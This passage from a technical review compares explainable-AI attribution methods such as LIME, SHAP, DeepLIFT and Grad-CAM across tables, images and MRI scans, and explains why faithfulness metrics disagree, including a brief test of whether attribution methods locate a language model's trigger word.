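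The top column also varied less between models with LIME than with SHAP. On the wine table, two models' top columns differed in less than 1% of comparisons with LIME and 12% with SHAP. On house prices, they differed in 3% with LIME and 10% with SHAP.

Spieker and colleagues do not establish whether one column dominates in all the models or whether LIME misses differences between them. LIME may be missing real differences, because with its default kernel width it mostly measures average effects across the table, which are probably similar in models of similar accuracy.

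### XAI-Units: networks with a known answer

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided part of this problem by building small networks by hand, so that they knew exactly how each one worked. They derived a correct score for every feature and measured each method's mean squared error:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
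| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| LIME, lasso regression | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gaps between them must come from estimation error. Lee and colleagues do not give the number of samples for either method.

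The network with cancelling features lets us separate the two errors. Suppose one feature adds 4 points and a switch cancels them. Lee and colleagues define the correct scores as +4 for the feature and −4 for the switch. Exact Shapley values are +2 and −2, because the feature adds 4 points if it comes before the switch and nothing if it comes after. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give both a score of zero.

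Exact Shapley values are therefore wrong by 2 points per feature and DeepLIFT by 4, so the squared error of the Shapley values is a quarter of DeepLIFT's 0.175, or 0.044. This is the target error, which more sampling cannot remove. Shapley value sampling came close to it, with an error of 0.055. KernelSHAP's error of 0.470 was about ten times the target error, so most of it was estimation error.

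Whether +2 and −2 are wrong is debatable, because the "correct" scores assume that the feature comes first and the switch second, while Shapley values average over both orders. People can know exactly how a network works and still disagree about how to divide credit for a joint effect.

The same convention explains DeepLIFT's perfect score on interacting features. Suppose salary adds 2 points for a young client and 6 for an old one. For an old client, Lee and colleagues assign all 6 points to salary and none to age, while exact Shapley values assign 4 to salary and 2 to age. DeepLIFT also lost its advantage on networks trained in the usual way, where its error was 0.089, compared with 0.074 for Shapley value sampling.

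A test on text comes closer to measuring estimation error alone. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. Ablation and exact Shapley values should both give that word nearly all the credit. Ablation scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14. Shapley value sampling took roughly ten times as long as the other methods.

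Software faults can cause estimation error that more samples cannot fix. On a network with irrelevant features, the DeepLIFT code in the Captum library had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a misplaced normalization step, and the error fell to zero once they corrected it.

Scores can also mislead when a model outputs them directly, with no estimation. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that produces a new set of linear weights for every row, which users read as the explanation. Suppose the network has learned to predict x₁ + 3x₂. For the row (2, 4), the prediction is 14. The weights 1 and 3 give this result, but so do 7 and 0. The second pair would imply that x₂ has no effect, although it accounts for 12 of the 14 points. Hammer and colleagues rule out such solutions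 by adding a training penalty that makes the weights predict nearby rows as well.

### A small comparison on tables and images

Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026), in *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, a study from Lublin in Poland, compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME on three image datasets and SHAP and LIME on three tables. Each cell gives the time per explanation and the fidelity, a score for how well the explanation reflects the model's decision, where 1 is best:

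| Data | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 0.16 s, 0.68 | 24.2 s, 0.73 | 15.7 s, 0.42 |
| Brain scans | 0.47 s, 0.95 | 28.3 s, 0.80 | 43.7 s, 0.78 |
| X-rays of wheat grains | 0.11 s, 0.72 | 13.1 s, 0.90 | 5.8 s, 0.32 |
| Iris flowers (table) | – | 0.15 s, 0.88 | 0.02 s, 0.96 |
| Wine quality (table) | – | 3.0 s, 0.52 | 0.24 s, 0.35 |
| Wheat grains (table) | – | 0.72 s, 0.67 | 0.14 s, 0.56 |

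The slowest method had the highest fidelity on four of the six datasets, and the fastest had the highest on the other two, the brain scans and the iris flowers. On the images, LIME took about 50 to 100 times as long as Grad-CAM and always had lower fidelity.

These numbers are weak evidence for choosing a method. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz don't state the version of SHAP, the sampling settings, the hardware or the number of cases they explained. They define each metric in one sentence, without a formula.

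The metrics also rank the methods differently. On handwritten characters, SHAP came first on fidelity and last on comprehensiveness, which measures how well an explanation captures the most influential features. LIME has the same comprehensiveness (0.147) and the same stability (0.732) on the brain scans as on the wheat X-rays, which may be a copying error.

### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

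Guo and colleagues compared 15 methods on retinal scans using DeiT. LRP scored highest on one metric and lowest on another, even though both metrics compare a method's scores with changes in the prediction. In their vision benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on a related metric.

Interactions are one reason for such conflicts. Guo and colleagues prove that a single explanation would be best on all ten metrics if its scores always put sets of features in the right order, so that a set with a higher total score also has a bigger effect when it is removed. They assume that such an explanation exists, but the invented borrower shows that it may not:

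- Removing the high balance alone lowers the prediction by 30 points and removing the new job alone lowers it by 10, so the balance needs the higher score.
- Once the late payment is gone, removing the balance as well changes nothing, while removing the new job lowers the prediction by another 10 points. The new job would need the higher score.

No list of three scores can meet both requirements. For a model like this, metrics that remove different sets of features can disagree even if they contain no errors.

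The test's filling matters as well. When "missing" means "no", the borrower's Shapley order is late payment, high balance, new job. When the stand-in values come from a borrower who has also paid late, the order is high balance, new job, late payment. The deletion test gives these average heights, where lower is better:

| | Test fills with "no" | Test fills from the late payer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation computed with "no" | 26.7 | 53.3 |
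| Explanation computed from the late payer | 36.7 | 40.0 |

Each explanation scores higher than the other when the test fills in removed features the same way that explanation does. Both explanations are exact, so estimation error does not cause the difference. A test that uses zeros therefore favours methods that also use zeros.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of filling on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They repeated the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing patches. Attention masking excludes a patch from the transformer's calculation, so it needs no replacement value. Lower areas are better:

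| How the test removes patches | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Scan's own minimum brightness | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange patches, whichever part of the breast they covered. With attention masking, there were large differences between the same methods. Someone testing only with black patches might have concluded that none of these maps was faithful.

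Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout changed order depending on how the removed parts of the image were filled. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Gradient Attention Rollout was also slightly ahead when the test counted only the first 30% of removals.

Another problem, according to the study, is that the deletion test favors Grad-CAM. The test tracks the score of one class, and Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while Attention Rollout makes one map for all classes.

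To remove that advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst result apart from a random order, while Attention Rollout had 0.413. Grad-CAM's original result is the relevant one for someone who wants to know why the network chose "malignant", because they need a map for that class. But that result does not show that Grad-CAM is generally better at finding the regions a transformer uses.

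The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may differ for a better model. The study is still valid, because an explanation should be faithful even to a poor model.

Retraining the model after removing features is another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark that did this and found that several attribution methods performed close to random. However, like the retraining test by Ullah and colleagues, the benchmark does not measure faithfulness to the original model.

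### Randomizing the model instead of the input

In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors proposed a check that keeps every feature but replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. It then compares the maps from before and after. A second version compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to Poolpol and colleagues, the check showed that some methods' maps can be insensitive to the model's weights or to the labels.

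If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot explain what the network learned. For example, an edge detector run on a photograph of a dog would draw the same outline of the animal for any network. A person might find that outline plausible, but it would fail the check.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. Binder and colleagues objected that pure noise passes easily, and estimation error also makes passing easier. LIME with ten samples gives a different map on every run, so its maps would change after randomization even if they had nothing to do with the weights. To allow for this, a tester should first measure how much the maps differ between two runs on the unchanged network.

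The check also cannot detect target error. LRP's scores on a table change when the weights do, but LRP still compares each row with a row of zeros, which may not be the comparison the user wants.

Binder and colleagues also objected that part of a faithful map should stay unchanged after randomization. In the ResNet example where a shortcut contributed 3 and a block contributed 1, three quarters of the relevance bypasses the block, so randomizing the block should leave much of the map in place. The amount of change in the maps is therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.
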